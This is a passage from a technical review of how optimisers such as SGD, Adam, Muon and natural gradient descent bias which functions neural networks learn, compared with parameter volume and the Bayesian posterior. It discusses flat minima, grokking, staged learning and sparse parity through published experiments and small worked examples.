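where γ and ε describe the gradient noise. The variance takes about 1/(2ηh) steps to level off. At a learning rate of 0.1, that is 5 steps for a curvature of 1 and 5 million for a curvature of one in a million. A run of ordinary length therefore explores only part of a broad valley, and the rest of the valley's volume has no influence on it. Ignashin and colleagues found the predicted split between confined and wandering directions in image and language models. The formula relies on their observation that gradient noise is roughly proportional to curvature, and on independent fluctuations in different directions.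 On this account SGD drifts along large, degenerate regions once it is in them, but nothing makes it choose between regions in proportion to their volume.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, reach a conclusion closer to the volume hypothesis. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which a particle moves more slowly than in open space because many routes are blocked. The distance that the weights travel grows as t^α, with

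α = d_s / (2λ)

where λ is the local learning coefficient and d_s, the spectral dimension, measures how fast SGD spreads into the volume available to it. Ordinary Brownian motion has α = 1/2. A language model with 33 million parameters came close to that, at 0.49. For ResNet18, an image classifier, α was 0.004, so ten times as much training would move the weights only about 1% further. At that stage, the classifier can hardly be sampling anything by volume, and whatever selected its function must have acted earlier.

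From this model they derive a local steady state, a version of the Bayesian posterior adjusted for how accessible each area is to SGD. They predict that SGD concentrates more heavily than the posterior in degenerate areas, which have low λ. To test this, they trained many small networks on points in two interleaved crescents, grouped the solutions into clusters and compared the clusters' frequencies with an approximate posterior. One cluster was more frequent under SGD than under the posterior, but after the adjustment the two distributions nearly agreed, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

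The agreement is weaker evidence than this number suggests, because the adjustment contains a length scale ξ that the researchers chose by checking which values made theory and experiment match. In their formula, noise has the effect of a temperature

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

and since d_s is at most λ, D falls with λ if ξ is above 1 and rises with λ if ξ is below 1. They describe diffusion as faster where λ is low, which requires ξ above 1, but the value they used in the test was 0.5. The theory also assumes large batches, a small learning rate and an approximate steady state, and it does not cover Adam. The steady state is the main point of conflict with Ignashin and colleagues, who find none in the flat directions that make a region degenerate.

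### Drifting along a set of minima

Even with ideal noise, it is not obvious how a network's parameters move once its loss is zero. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies Langevin dynamics in the limit where the loss confines the parameters to the set of exact minima.

The loss L = x⁴y² is a simple case. It is zero on both axes, with a learning coefficient of 1/2 on the x-axis and 1/4 on the y-axis. If training starts on the x-axis, away from the origin, the gradient is zero and plain gradient descent does not move. With noise, the parameters wander slightly off the axis, and the loss stays below a cutoff c as long as |y| is less than √c/x². This valley gets wider towards the origin, so the noise produces an average drift of −2/x along the axis, which becomes stronger as x shrinks. The process reaches the origin, moves onto the y-axis and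 never returns to the x-axis.

Larsson's calculation for general losses suggests that the parameters likewise move to increasingly degenerate sets of minima until they reach the most degenerate one connected to their starting point. This preference aligns with volume because the pull comes from the width of the valley. But a large region has no effect if no path of zero loss connects it to the starting point.

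Larsson derived the limiting motion on each set of minima but did not prove that Langevin dynamics converges to it. The method also requires an analytic loss, which rules out ReLU networks, and noise that is equal in all directions. It therefore does not cover noise that follows the Hessian, the realistic kind for minibatches, which Larsson singles out as a case of particular interest. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as a central open question whether the geometry of singular learning theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

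### Margins and norms

These theories concern noise, but even noiseless training has preferences. In the threshold unit, long training by gradient descent turned the weights towards the maximum-margin direction and eliminated a function with a quarter of the posterior probability. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that other optimisers have a similar preference but measure the margin differently. For labels y_i of −1 or +1, the margin is

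min_i y_i f(x_i; θ/‖θ‖)

the smallest output on the correct side after rescaling the weights to length 1. Under gradient descent, the length ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. Under Adam, it is the largest absolute value of any weight. Under Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix, it is the most that any layer's matrix can stretch a vector.

The consequence can be seen in a unit with two weights trained on one example, the input (2, 1) with a positive label. Every gradient descent step is a multiple of (2, 1), so the weights eventually point in that direction. Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by that coordinate's typical size, so its steps are multiples of (1, 1) and the weights eventually point that way instead. Both optimisers drive the loss towards zero. On the new input (1, −1.5), the gradient descent direction gives 2 − 1.5,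 which is positive, and the Adam direction gives 1 − 1.5, which is negative. Among random Gaussian weights that fit the training example, 54% label the new input positive. The posterior is therefore split almost evenly, whereas long training always produces a positive label with gradient descent and a negative one with Adam.

Margin maximisation is therefore a preference that the optimiser adds to any preference for large volume. Gradient descent's version is linked to the Gaussian prior, because the largest margin comes from the smallest weights that give every example an output of at least 1, and a Gaussian centred on zero has its highest density at small weights. But the region around the point of highest density can contain a negligible share of the total volume. Adam's version does not have this link to the prior.

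The proof covers networks whose output is smooth in the weights and scales as a fixed power of their size, so its main results exclude ordinary ReLU units. It also assumes infinitesimal steps on the full training set, a decaying learning rate, and weights whose direction converges. It guarantees only that the limiting direction satisfies local conditions for the largest margin. Gronich and Vardi also omit the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In a 2021 analysis that kept the constant, Adam maximised the same margin as gradient descent, because the gradients eventually become so small that the constant dominates. Gronich and Vardi argue that practical training usually ends long before then.

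### Large steps and flat minima

In a direction with curvature h, each gradient step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If ηh is greater than 2, the distance grows, so gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose largest curvature exceeds 2/η. Researchers call this limit the edge of stability.

The two-weight ReLU network from earlier has minima at (1, 1), with a largest curvature of 4, and at (10, 0.1), with a largest curvature of 200. At a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is 20, so only the first is stable. To see why training might move towards flatter minima instead of diverging, let δ = w₁w₂ − 1 be the network's error. One step of gradient descent changes the imbalance between the weights to

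(w₁² − w₂²)(1 − 4η²δ²)

Near a stable minimum, δ vanishes quickly and the imbalance hardly changes. Near an unstable minimum, δ oscillates, and each moderate swing makes the weights more equal. Minima with equal weights are the flattest, so the swings continue until the curvature falls below the limit, unless the run diverges or the unit switches off.

*Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* (2022) analyses related matrix problems and reports that, in networks trained on MNIST, the gradient lines up almost perfectly with the direction of greatest curvature. For larger networks, Lawrence Wang and Stephen Roberts proposed that the directions of greatest curvature rotate during an instability, and that this guides training towards flatter regions (summarised in the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*, 2026). *Can Stability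 be Detrimental?* (2024) tracked these directions through three instabilities. They rotated away smoothly each time, and stable training rotated them back. Although each direction changed a great deal, together they still spanned nearly the same subspace.

In the two-weight network, every minimum with w₁ positive computes the same function, so the preference for flatness affects which weights the optimiser finds but does not change P_OPT(f|S). It can change P_OPT(f|S) only when some functions have flatter minima than others.

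The preference for flatness is also only loosely related to volume, because the stability limit applies to the largest curvature, while volume depends on all of them. Consider two minima with ten parameters each. The first has one curvature of 100 and nine of 0.000001, and the second has ten curvatures of 1. Within a quadratic approximation, the low-loss region around the first has about 10^26 times the volume, but with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can settle only at the second. Seeking flatness can therefore lead away from a very large region that has a single steep direction. It favours larger volume when all the curvatures fall together, which may explain why smaller batches and sharpness-aware minimisation increased local volume in the experiments of Fan and colleagues.

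### Flat solutions that memorise

Wen, Li and Ma (2023) proved in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* that the flattest solutions do not always generalise, so a preference for flat minima is not enough on its own to explain generalisation. The inputs in their proof are lists of d numbers, each −1 or 1, and the label is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of all the curvatures.

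For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, all the flattest solutions generalise if there are somewhat more training examples than input dimensions. With biases in the first layer, one of the flattest solutions memorises the training set. It has one hidden unit for each training example, which responds only to that example. On all other inputs, the network outputs zero, which counts as an error. With 30 input dimensions and 100 training examples, it would be right on about one in every 11 million possible inputs. Another solution, with only four active units, is exactly as flat and gets every input right.

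They can tie because, once a network fits the data under squared error, the trace is

(2/n) Σ_i ‖∇_θ f(x_i)‖²

and this sum contains only the n training inputs. It measures how sensitive the outputs on those inputs are to the weights, and the network can do anything elsewhere.

Wen and colleagues then trained networks with 30 inputs and 100 examples, using sharpness-aware minimisation with a batch size of 1.

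| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did sharpness-aware minimisation generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, on suitable training sets | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

The first normalisation method rescales the hidden units' values across examples, and the second rescales them across units. In the network with biases, sharpness-aware minimisation found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse, and its test performance began to decline after 4,000 passes through the data. In the network with layer normalisation, a memorising solution is again among the flattest, yet training found one that generalised almost perfectly, so some preference other than flatness must have decided between equally flat solutions.

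Parameter volume is one possible explanation. In a network with 100 hidden units, the memorising solution uses all of them and the perfect solution uses only four. Buzaglo and colleagues showed how spare units can add to a function's volume. But with biases, the perfect solution still has 96 spare units, and training failed to generalise. Nobody has measured the volumes in these networks, so the experiment shows that flatness is insufficient but doesn't identify what else affected the result.

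### SGD, Adam and Muon

Researchers can also test for optimiser preferences by changing only the optimiser. *Same Error, Different Function* includes such a test on forecasting how much share prices will fluctuate. For each of four architectures, training runs with SGD, Adam and Muon started from the same weights and used the same data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons between two optimisers, the resulting models' predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those from repeated runs with one optimiser. The exception was the comparison between Adam and Muon in a transformer.

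The networks' predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, although the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. Here the networks matched in test error, and the task is so noisy that none of them beat a simple linear model with hand-chosen features. When the data constrain the learned function this weakly, the optimiser has more influence on it.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives a clearer case, in which two optimisers fit the training data perfectly but only one generalises. A linear network had seven input formats and seven output formats, which shared one hidden layer. The task was always to turn each of four numbers into a particular vector, but each input format encoded the numbers differently. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output formats. SGD generalised to the other 35, while a simplified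 Muon learned the 14 separately and did badly on the rest. The hidden layer had an approximate rank of 4 under SGD, exactly what the task needs, and a much higher rank under simplified Muon.

The difference comes from the order of learning. Muon changes each update matrix so that its singular values are all approximately 1 (exactly 1 in the simplified version), which gives every principal direction equal strength. In a two-layer linear network that starts with small weights, gradient descent learns the components of the task one at a time, and a component of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. If two components have strengths 4 and 1, the weaker takes four times as long. Simplified Muon learns both at the same speed and needs time proportional to √s, so it finishes the weaker one first. Gradient descent therefore passes through low-rank solutions before it reaches more complex ones,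 while simplified Muon skips this stage.

This experiment does not show that SGD follows volume and Muon departs from it. In matrix factorisation, random weights that fit the data fail to generalise when the network is wide relative to its depth. The shared hidden layer here had 64 units for a task of rank 4, so random weights that fit the training data might also have failed on the unseen combinations. If so, SGD's preference for low rank adds something useful that volume does not provide. Sampling random networks would settle the matter, but Dragutinović and colleagues did not do this.

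Neither optimiser's preference is always better. In another experiment, they added a single bright pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that revealed the digit. SGD relied more on the handwriting and Muon more on the pixel, so SGD did better on images without the pixel. As they made the pixel brighter, Muon overtook SGD on those images, presumably because the pixel had become the stronger component and SGD learned it first.

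*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) likewise reports a disadvantage of gradient descent. On clusters of points that call for a curved boundary, a two-layer ReLU network learned a straight one when trained by gradient descent. When trained with Adam, it learned a curved boundary that was closer to the best possible and more accurate on new data. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) cautions that such results depend on the rule to be learned. Another experiment in *The Rich and the Simple* used a rule that a network can learn in stages, starting from a single input. A parity rule, which depends on whether an even or odd number of inputs are on, has no such first step, because no smaller group of its inputs gives any information about the label.

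When runs are compared after the same number of training steps, a difference in progress can look like a preference of the optimiser. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, therefore compared runs at the same training loss. They varied an exponent p that controls how strongly each parameter's update is rescaled, where p = 0 is close to SGD with momentum and p = 1/2 is close to Adam. At equal loss, the effects of the learning rate mostly disappeared, but those of p remained. For a ResNet-18 trained on photographs in 100 classes, changing p also changed which images were hard to fit. A larger p lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on those with the highest loss. Most of these measurements concern gradients and updates, so they are more direct evidence that p changes the path of training than that it changes the final function.

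### Estimating the preference from the gradients

All these comparisons show that a preference exists without giving it a formula. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to recover one from the trained network. They suppose that the final weights minimise the loss L plus some unknown penalty R. At such a minimum the two gradients cancel:

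∇R(θ) = −∇L(θ)

The right-hand side is computable, so one can propose a family of penalties and find the member that fits best.

Suppose a model with one weight θ has the loss (2 − θ)²/2 and training stops early at θ = 1.5. The remaining downhill gradient is 0.5. A penalty of λθ²/2 has gradient 1.5λ at that point, so the two balance when λ = 1/3, and minimising the loss with that penalty gives θ = 1.5. Some λ always works for one weight, but in a network with a million weights the same λ must satisfy a million equations, so there may be no λ for which the penalty gives the same weights as early stopping.

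The method recovered known penalties and the squared-weight penalty that theory predicts for early stopping. Rudoler and colleagues also used it to estimate a similar effect of dropout, which switches off random units during training. A squared-weight penalty has the same form as the logarithm of a Gaussian prior, so in principle the estimate could show whether a training method acts like a narrower prior. But a good fit does not show that training with the penalty would produce the same network, so Rudoler and colleagues recommend retraining with the explicit penalty to check. Comparing the result with P_B(f|S) would also require sampling functions.

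### Natural gradient and the parameter-function map

If the parameter-function map gives gradient descent its useful preferences, an optimiser that ignores the map should lose them. Natural gradient descent comes close to this. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how much each change in the weights alters the network's output probabilities:

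θ_new = θ − ηF⁻¹∇L(θ)

Two networks that express the same functions through different parameters then follow the same path through function space, given infinitesimal steps and some technical conditions.

In *Depth Without the Magic*, Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár (2021) tested the consequences on linear classifiers with 1,000 inputs, of which only 20 mattered. In one version, each coefficient β was the product of two weights. When the two weights are equal, gradient descent changes β at a rate proportional to β, so large coefficients grow fastest and most of the others stay near zero. Networks with two or three such layers reached up to 90% accuracy with fewer training examples than inputs. Natural gradient descent, with F computed on the training examples, did no better than chance.

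Natural gradient descent removes a preference that agrees with parameter volume. With L layers of this kind, ordinary gradient descent favours classifiers with a small sum of |β|^(2/L). If the weights are independent standard Gaussians, the prior density of a large coefficient falls roughly as e^(−(L/2)|β|^(2/L)), which penalises the same quantity. Kerekes and colleagues also proved that natural gradient descent is insensitive to any invertible linear transformation of the inputs. This rules out the usual preference for large margins, which ordinary gradient descent adds to the effect of volume. The prior still has some influence, because the random starting weights determine the function from which training begins.

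*NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in the geometry of trained networks. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, natural gradient descent consistently reached solutions with a higher estimated learning coefficient than SGD did. Making F closer to a multiple of the identity matrix, which makes the method more like SGD, reduced the coefficient.

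They also trained a network with SGD until the coefficient stabilised, then either continued with SGD or switched to natural gradient descent. The coefficient often rose after the switch, as though training were leaving a degenerate region. Raising SGD's learning rate did not have this effect. They conclude that F⁻¹, rather than larger steps near degenerate minima, steers training away from those minima. This is the most direct evidence that an optimiser can disfavour large volume, but it is still indirect. A higher coefficient guarantees a smaller volume only at small enough loss cutoffs, and Saghir and colleagues did not compare the functions.

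Natural gradient descent can sample a single bowl more faithfully by volume, even if it is less likely to end up in the largest region. If the minibatch noise is proportional to the curvature and F equals the Hessian, then F⁻¹ is, up to a constant, the correction that Mandt and colleagues derived. In the bowl with curvatures 1 and 4, this correction changes the variance ratio from SGD's 1 back to the Langevin value of 4.

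## When the loss landscape keeps training away from large-volume functions

The optimiser preferences described above change how likely training is to find each function it can reach. The loss landscape can also prevent training from reaching a function at all, even one that occupies nearly all the parameter volume that fits the data. This may happen if the gradient leads the network into a small region of parameter space, or becomes too weak to move it out of one.

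### Starting from memorised random labels

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) deliberately chose a bad starting point in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels in each copy, gave every copy a random label and trained a network to fit these copies. They then trained this network on the original images with the true labels.

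With plain SGD, a ResNet18 fitted the true CIFAR-10 labels perfectly from either starting point, but its test accuracy was 84.8% from random weights and 56.0% from the memorised labels. The same thing happened with three other architectures and three other datasets, the largest with about 123,000 images. On CIFAR-100, the drop in test accuracy reached 40 percentage points.

In the second stage, plain SGD moved the weights very little, just enough to fit the true labels. The distance from the memorised start was 0.21 times the length of the final weight vector, compared with 0.95 times from a random start.

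Three common additions to SGD mostly removed the effect. Two of these were weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, and momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to the current one.

| Added to plain SGD | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, memorised start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
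| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation, which penalises complicated models, matters much more than researchers had thought. Their momentum result doesn't fit this conclusion well, because momentum closed almost the whole gap by itself without penalising anything. At their setting of 0.9, momentum makes steps about ten times as long wherever the gradient stays constant, so larger steps may be the real cause. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually large learning rate could also force an escape.

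They also found that with all three additions the network moved a relative distance of 12.4 from the memorised start, which they took as a sign that it had escaped. But this distance is measured in lengths of the final weight vector, so the starting vector must have been at least 11 times as long as the final one, and most of the distance came from the weights shrinking.

Nobody measured the volumes of these solutions. Fan and colleagues trained networks with some wrong labels, and those networks had small local volumes. But they still fitted the wrong labels when training ended, and Liu's networks did not have to fit any, so the comparison is only suggestive.

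The experiment is consistent with P_OPT matching P_B, because P_OPT averages over random starting weights, which almost never fit a large set of random labels. But it shows that SGD does not reach large-volume functions from every starting point. This mechanism could override a strong bias in ordinary training only if random starts often lay in the basins of bad solutions. They seem not to, since separate runs from random starts generalise about equally well. The risk is greater when training happens in stages, because the first task determines where the second one starts.

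More passes through the data don't help once the network fits every example exactly, because the gradient and the minibatch noise then vanish. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) reports an experiment that started from a similar network, with 100% training accuracy and 48% test accuracy, and added random noise to the labels during training. The noise kept the weights moving until they reached flatter solutions that generalised well. Label noise favours flatness rather than volume, so it can improve generalisation without restoring the exact ordering of functions by volume. Weight decay comes closer to restoring that ordering, since it corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the weights.

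### Memorising long before generalising

Training can also get stuck from an ordinary random start. In grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022 in small transformers learning modular arithmetic, a network memorises its training set long before it generalises.

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, which reported the large high-entropy advantage mentioned earlier, examines where the volume lies during this delay. Zhang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on three rules that combine two numbers x and y and keep only the remainder after division by 67. The training set was half of the 4,489 possible pairs. They then used the molecular-dynamics version of the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate the volume at each combination of training loss and test accuracy.

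For the rules x + y and x² + y, typical networks with a low training loss generalised well. In runs with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, the loss fell first while test accuracy stayed low, and accuracy rose afterwards. While accuracy rose, the volume did not dip and the training loss did not have to increase. So for thousands of steps the network computed a memorising function, although most of the volume at that loss belonged to functions that generalise.

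The result was different for the third rule, x³ + xy² + y. The trained networks never learned it, and typical networks didn't generalise either, reaching at most about 20% accuracy, compared with 1.5% for guessing. Sampling by volume would also have failed, so the optimiser did not cause the failure.

Zhang and colleagues compare the delay to the formation of glass. When a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to settle into an orderly arrangement, they freeze in a disordered one, which then changes extremely slowly. The training loss corresponds to energy. Adam lowers the loss so quickly that the network ends up among memorising solutions, where the gradients are too small to move it away.

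The comparison to glass predicts that slower "cooling" should remove the delay. The team built an optimiser, WanD, that adds random noise and pushes the network away from training losses it has already visited often. With WanD, training and test accuracy on x + y rose almost together. But WanD needed about 2,000 steps to generalise, roughly as many as AdamW, so it closed the gap by fitting the training data later. This agrees with the comparison to glass, though it makes WanD less useful as a remedy than it first seems.

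The absence of a dip in volume is weaker evidence than it looks, because the map has only two coordinates. Suppose that memorising networks have 5% test accuracy, generalising networks have 100%, and a large third group in a remote part of parameter space has 50%. Volume on the map could then rise smoothly as accuracy increases from 5% to 100%, even if no easy path joins the memorising networks to the generalising ones. The measurements show that generalising networks are plentiful, but not that they are easy to reach from a memorising one.

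### Slow weights and random swaps

In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, an overlapping team (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the comparison by measuring how far the weights moved as the same kind of transformer trained on x² + y. At first, a layer's weights moved a distance of about 1 over 20 passes through the data. The distance moved over 20 passes had dropped to about 0.01 after 100 passes of training, and was near 0.0001 by 10,000.

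They also copied the network at various times, disturbed the copies with tiny random noise and measured how similar their weights remained. Copies made at the start soon drifted apart, but copies made after 100 or 1,000 passes stayed almost identical for a long time. Glasses similarly respond less to a disturbance the longer they have been frozen. The path of the weights also became nearly straight once the network had memorised its training set.

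Any slow, smooth drift would give a straight path and keep the copies together, so these observations are not specific to a glass. Each step used the whole training set, so the added noise was the only source of randomness in the training. The networks had already generalised by the time their paths became less straight, so ordinary training does not seem to have found the rule by wandering among alternatives.

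The interventions are more informative. Whenever the path became nearly straight, Chan and colleagues randomly swapped about 1% of the weights within a layer and undid the swap if it raised the loss above its value before training. Networks then generalised after about 650 passes, compared with 3,000 for AdamW. Adding strong random noise to the weights had a similar effect. Neither intervention used weight decay, so noise alone can end the delay. However, the limit on the loss was so loose that a swap could wipe out almost everything the network had memorised, so some of the speed-up may come from partial restarts.

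### Shrinking weights, barriers and random walks

Other explanations of the delay give volume a different role. In one, the network quickly fits the training set, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights while the loss stays low, until the network reaches a solution that generalises. This takes time proportional to 1/λ, where λ here is the strength of the decay. Zhang and colleagues found that holding the length of the weight vector at 30 mostly removed the delay, which fits this account. But WanD generalised while the length grew to about 175, so small weights are not necessary for generalisation, although their shrinking may still drive the change in ordinary AdamW runs.

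*How to explain grokking* (2024) bases its explanation on parameter volume. It describes training after memorisation as a random walk among zero-loss parameter settings, from narrow ravines into wide valleys. With a smaller training set, the region where the walk starts is larger, so the walk takes longer to leave it. This would explain why the delay before generalisation grows exponentially as the training set shrinks. But this explanation depends on a source of randomness, and the experiments by Chan and colleagues show that grokking also happens with almost none.

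Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that the network is trapped behind a barrier in the loss. They studied a three-layer linear network with weight decay. For one component of the task, with strength s, the loss is

(a − s)²/2 + (β/2)a^(2/3)

where a is how much of the component the network has learned and β is the strength of the decay. With s = 0.8 and β = 0.32, learning a tiny amount, a = 0.001, improves the fit by 0.0008 but adds 0.0016 to the penalty. Learning more, a = 0.1, improves the fit by 0.075 and adds only 0.034. The network would do better with the component than without it, but the first small step towards it raises the loss.

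From random weights, this network learned both components of its task in about 10 passes. When Ersoy and Wiesner started it from a setting that lacked one component, it stayed there for about 5,500 passes and then escaped abruptly. The average escape time τ followed the law for a particle that random jolts push over a barrier:

ln τ = constant + cB/η

where B is the batch size, η is the learning rate and c depends on the barrier. Larger batches or smaller steps therefore lengthen the delay exponentially.

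The experiment shows that barriers can cause long delays that end suddenly, but it does not reproduce two important features of grokking. Random starts were not trapped, and a linear network of this kind cannot memorise its training set. In one run with 25 examples, the test error fell abruptly after about 1,500 passes, but the training error had not reached zero before that. The experiment also shows that weight decay doesn't always help, because it creates the barrier here.

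These accounts may each describe some networks. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) points out that two recent papers describing grokking as a choice between basins or a geometric transition each followed one network along one path. Testing a claim about volume requires many networks. Zhang's result seems to conflict with the shrinking local volume that Fan and colleagues measured during grokking, unless the generalising solutions lie in very many small regions.

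The delay overrides the volume ordering only if training stops early. Suppose a memorising network has the same chance of escaping at every step, with an average waiting time of 3,000 passes. If training stops after 300 passes, about 90% of runs still compute a memorising function, whether the generalising functions have ten times the volume of the memorising ones or 10^1000 times. In their MNIST experiments, Mingard and colleagues usually stopped at the first pass without training errors, which would end a typical grokking run before it generalised.

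Longer training, noise and weight decay can all restore the advantage of the large-volume functions for the learnable arithmetic rules. The evidence comes from one-layer transformers trained on arithmetic tasks, and Chan and colleagues leave open whether their intervention would help realistic vision or language models.

### Learning features one at a time

Training can also slow down long before a network fits its data. A saddle point is a parameter setting at which the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A linear network with two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − s)²/2 has one at w₁ = w₂ = 0. If both weights start at the same small positive value w, gradient descent in small steps makes them grow at the rate

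dw/dt = w(s − w²)

which is close to sw while w is small, so the growth is exponential. From a starting value of 0.001, a component of strength 1 takes roughly 7 units of time to learn, and one of strength 0.01 takes roughly 460. This is the strongest-first order that gradient descent followed in the comparison with Muon. Between components the network waits near a saddle point, so researchers call the process saddle-to-saddle learning.

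Stopping early therefore leaves a simple function that lacks the weaker components. A posterior based on little data also favours simple functions, so training and Bayesian updating on more data may go through similar stages. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares them in a network small enough to analyse. The network's task is to compress six numbers into two and then reconstruct all six. Only one of the six numbers is non-zero in each input.

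The network assigns each of the six features an arrow in the plane. In the solutions that matter, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five features and ignores one, and a hexagon represents all six. Singular learning theory approximates the posterior probability of the region around each solution by

ln P ≈ −(nL + λ ln n + c)

apart from a term common to all regions, where n is the number of training examples, L the loss, λ the learning coefficient and c a constant for that region.

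| Solution | Learning coefficient λ | Loss L |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a constant output for the missing feature | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The hexagon's advantage from lower loss grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the penalty for its higher complexity grows only as 1.5 ln n. The posterior should therefore concentrate on the pentagon when data are scarce and on the hexagon when they are plentiful. The predicted change was at about 600 examples, and in samples from the posterior it occurred between 600 and 700.

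Chen and colleagues then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to prefer the hexagon. They started the runs near a square, which represents four features. Some runs moved to the pentagon and then to the pentagon with a constant output. Chen and colleagues never saw SGD go from a pentagon to the hexagon.

The second of those steps clearly departs from the posterior. The pentagon with a constant output is as complex as the hexagon and has a higher loss. If we ignore the constants c, the hexagon is therefore more probable under the posterior at every sample size n, by a factor that grows exponentially with n. SGD went to the less probable of the two, presumably because it was easier to reach. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two may be far apart or separated by a high barrier, though steps from one to the other may also be too rare for the researchers to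 have seen any.

They propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every transition in SGD corresponds to one in the posterior. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two. The reverse does not hold, as the missing step to the hexagon shows. So even if the hypothesis is correct, we can use the posterior to work out which transitions are possible, but not which ones a training run will make.

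In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) consider the stronger hypothesis that after t steps, SGD prefers the solutions the posterior would prefer given some number of examples that grows with t. They use it to argue that training could favour a simple, misaligned solution for a while even when an aligned one has a lower loss. They acknowledge that SGD does not necessarily find the most probable parameters.

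Their evidence from language models is that small transformers learn which words tend to follow each other before they learn longer phrases, and only later learn to continue repeated patterns or match nested brackets. The posterior account predicts this order, but it would also arise if gradient descent learned the strongest patterns first. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to sample the posterior of such a model at several dataset sizes.

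Staged learning overrides the volume ordering only if a transition takes longer than the whole training run. Longer training is enough to escape a true saddle point, because some direction always leads down, and noise helps the network find it sooner. If a barrier separates the two solutions, longer training without noise does not help, and with noise the time needed to cross the barrier can grow exponentially with its height.

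### Parity and the missing gradient

In a sparse parity task, the input is a list of n bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones among k particular bits is odd or even. The learner has to discover which bits matter. With three relevant bits out of 50, there are 19,600 possible triples. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 20 examples are enough to identify the right triple with a probability of about 98%.

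The task is much harder for gradient descent because a parity rule gives no feedback for finding only some of the relevant bits. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) cites a lower bound which implies that, for every architecture, gradient descent with noisy gradients needs at least n^Ω(k) steps, where the exponent is proportional to k.

Networks do learn small cases. Barak and colleagues found that SGD solved the task within 100,000 steps for many kinds of network when the input had up to 30 bits, of which up to four were relevant. The error typically stayed near 50% for most of the run and then dropped suddenly.

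Barak and colleagues show that the network makes steady progress before its accuracy improves, rather than searching at random until it gets lucky. In a million runs, none succeeded unusually early, whereas a random search sometimes would. From the start, the gradient contains a weak signal about which inputs matter. For example, a single ReLU unit might have five inputs, coded as −1 and +1, and all its weights equal to 1. If the label is the product of the first two inputs and the loss rewards agreement between output and label, the average gradient is −0.19 for each of the two relevant weights and +0.06 for each of the other three, so gradient descent raises the relevant weights and lowers the rest.

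With n inputs and k relevant bits, the difference in gradient between relevant and irrelevant weights shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2). Ignoring constants, with 50 inputs it is about 0.02 for three relevant bits and about 2 × 10^−8 for ten. If we estimate the gradient from 25,000 examples, the random error is about 0.006, which is small enough to detect the difference for three relevant bits but not for ten.

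Whether this counts against the optimiser depends on how much volume parity has. Its prior is certainly tiny. Barak and colleagues note that the probability that a random network correlates even modestly with a sparse parity falls exponentially with n. This fits the finding of Mingard and colleagues that random networks favour functions that give most inputs the same label, since parity gives both labels equally often. Nearly all random networks that fit 20 examples will therefore compute something other than the parity. The examples are enough to pick out one parity from all the others, but the architecture doesn't restrict the network to parities.

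More data can reverse this, and the bound of Buzaglo and colleagues gives an estimate of how much is needed. A ReLU network with ten hidden units can compute the parity of ten chosen bits out of 50, using whole-number weights between −9 and 6. By the formula given earlier, a random network with 100 hidden units, the same 16 possible weight values and the extra scaling parameter that lets units switch off computes this parity with a probability of at least 10^−858. That is high enough that, with 25,000 examples, functions that are wrong on at least 10% of inputs make up less than 2 × 10^−38 of the fitting volume, except for a similarly tiny share of training sets.

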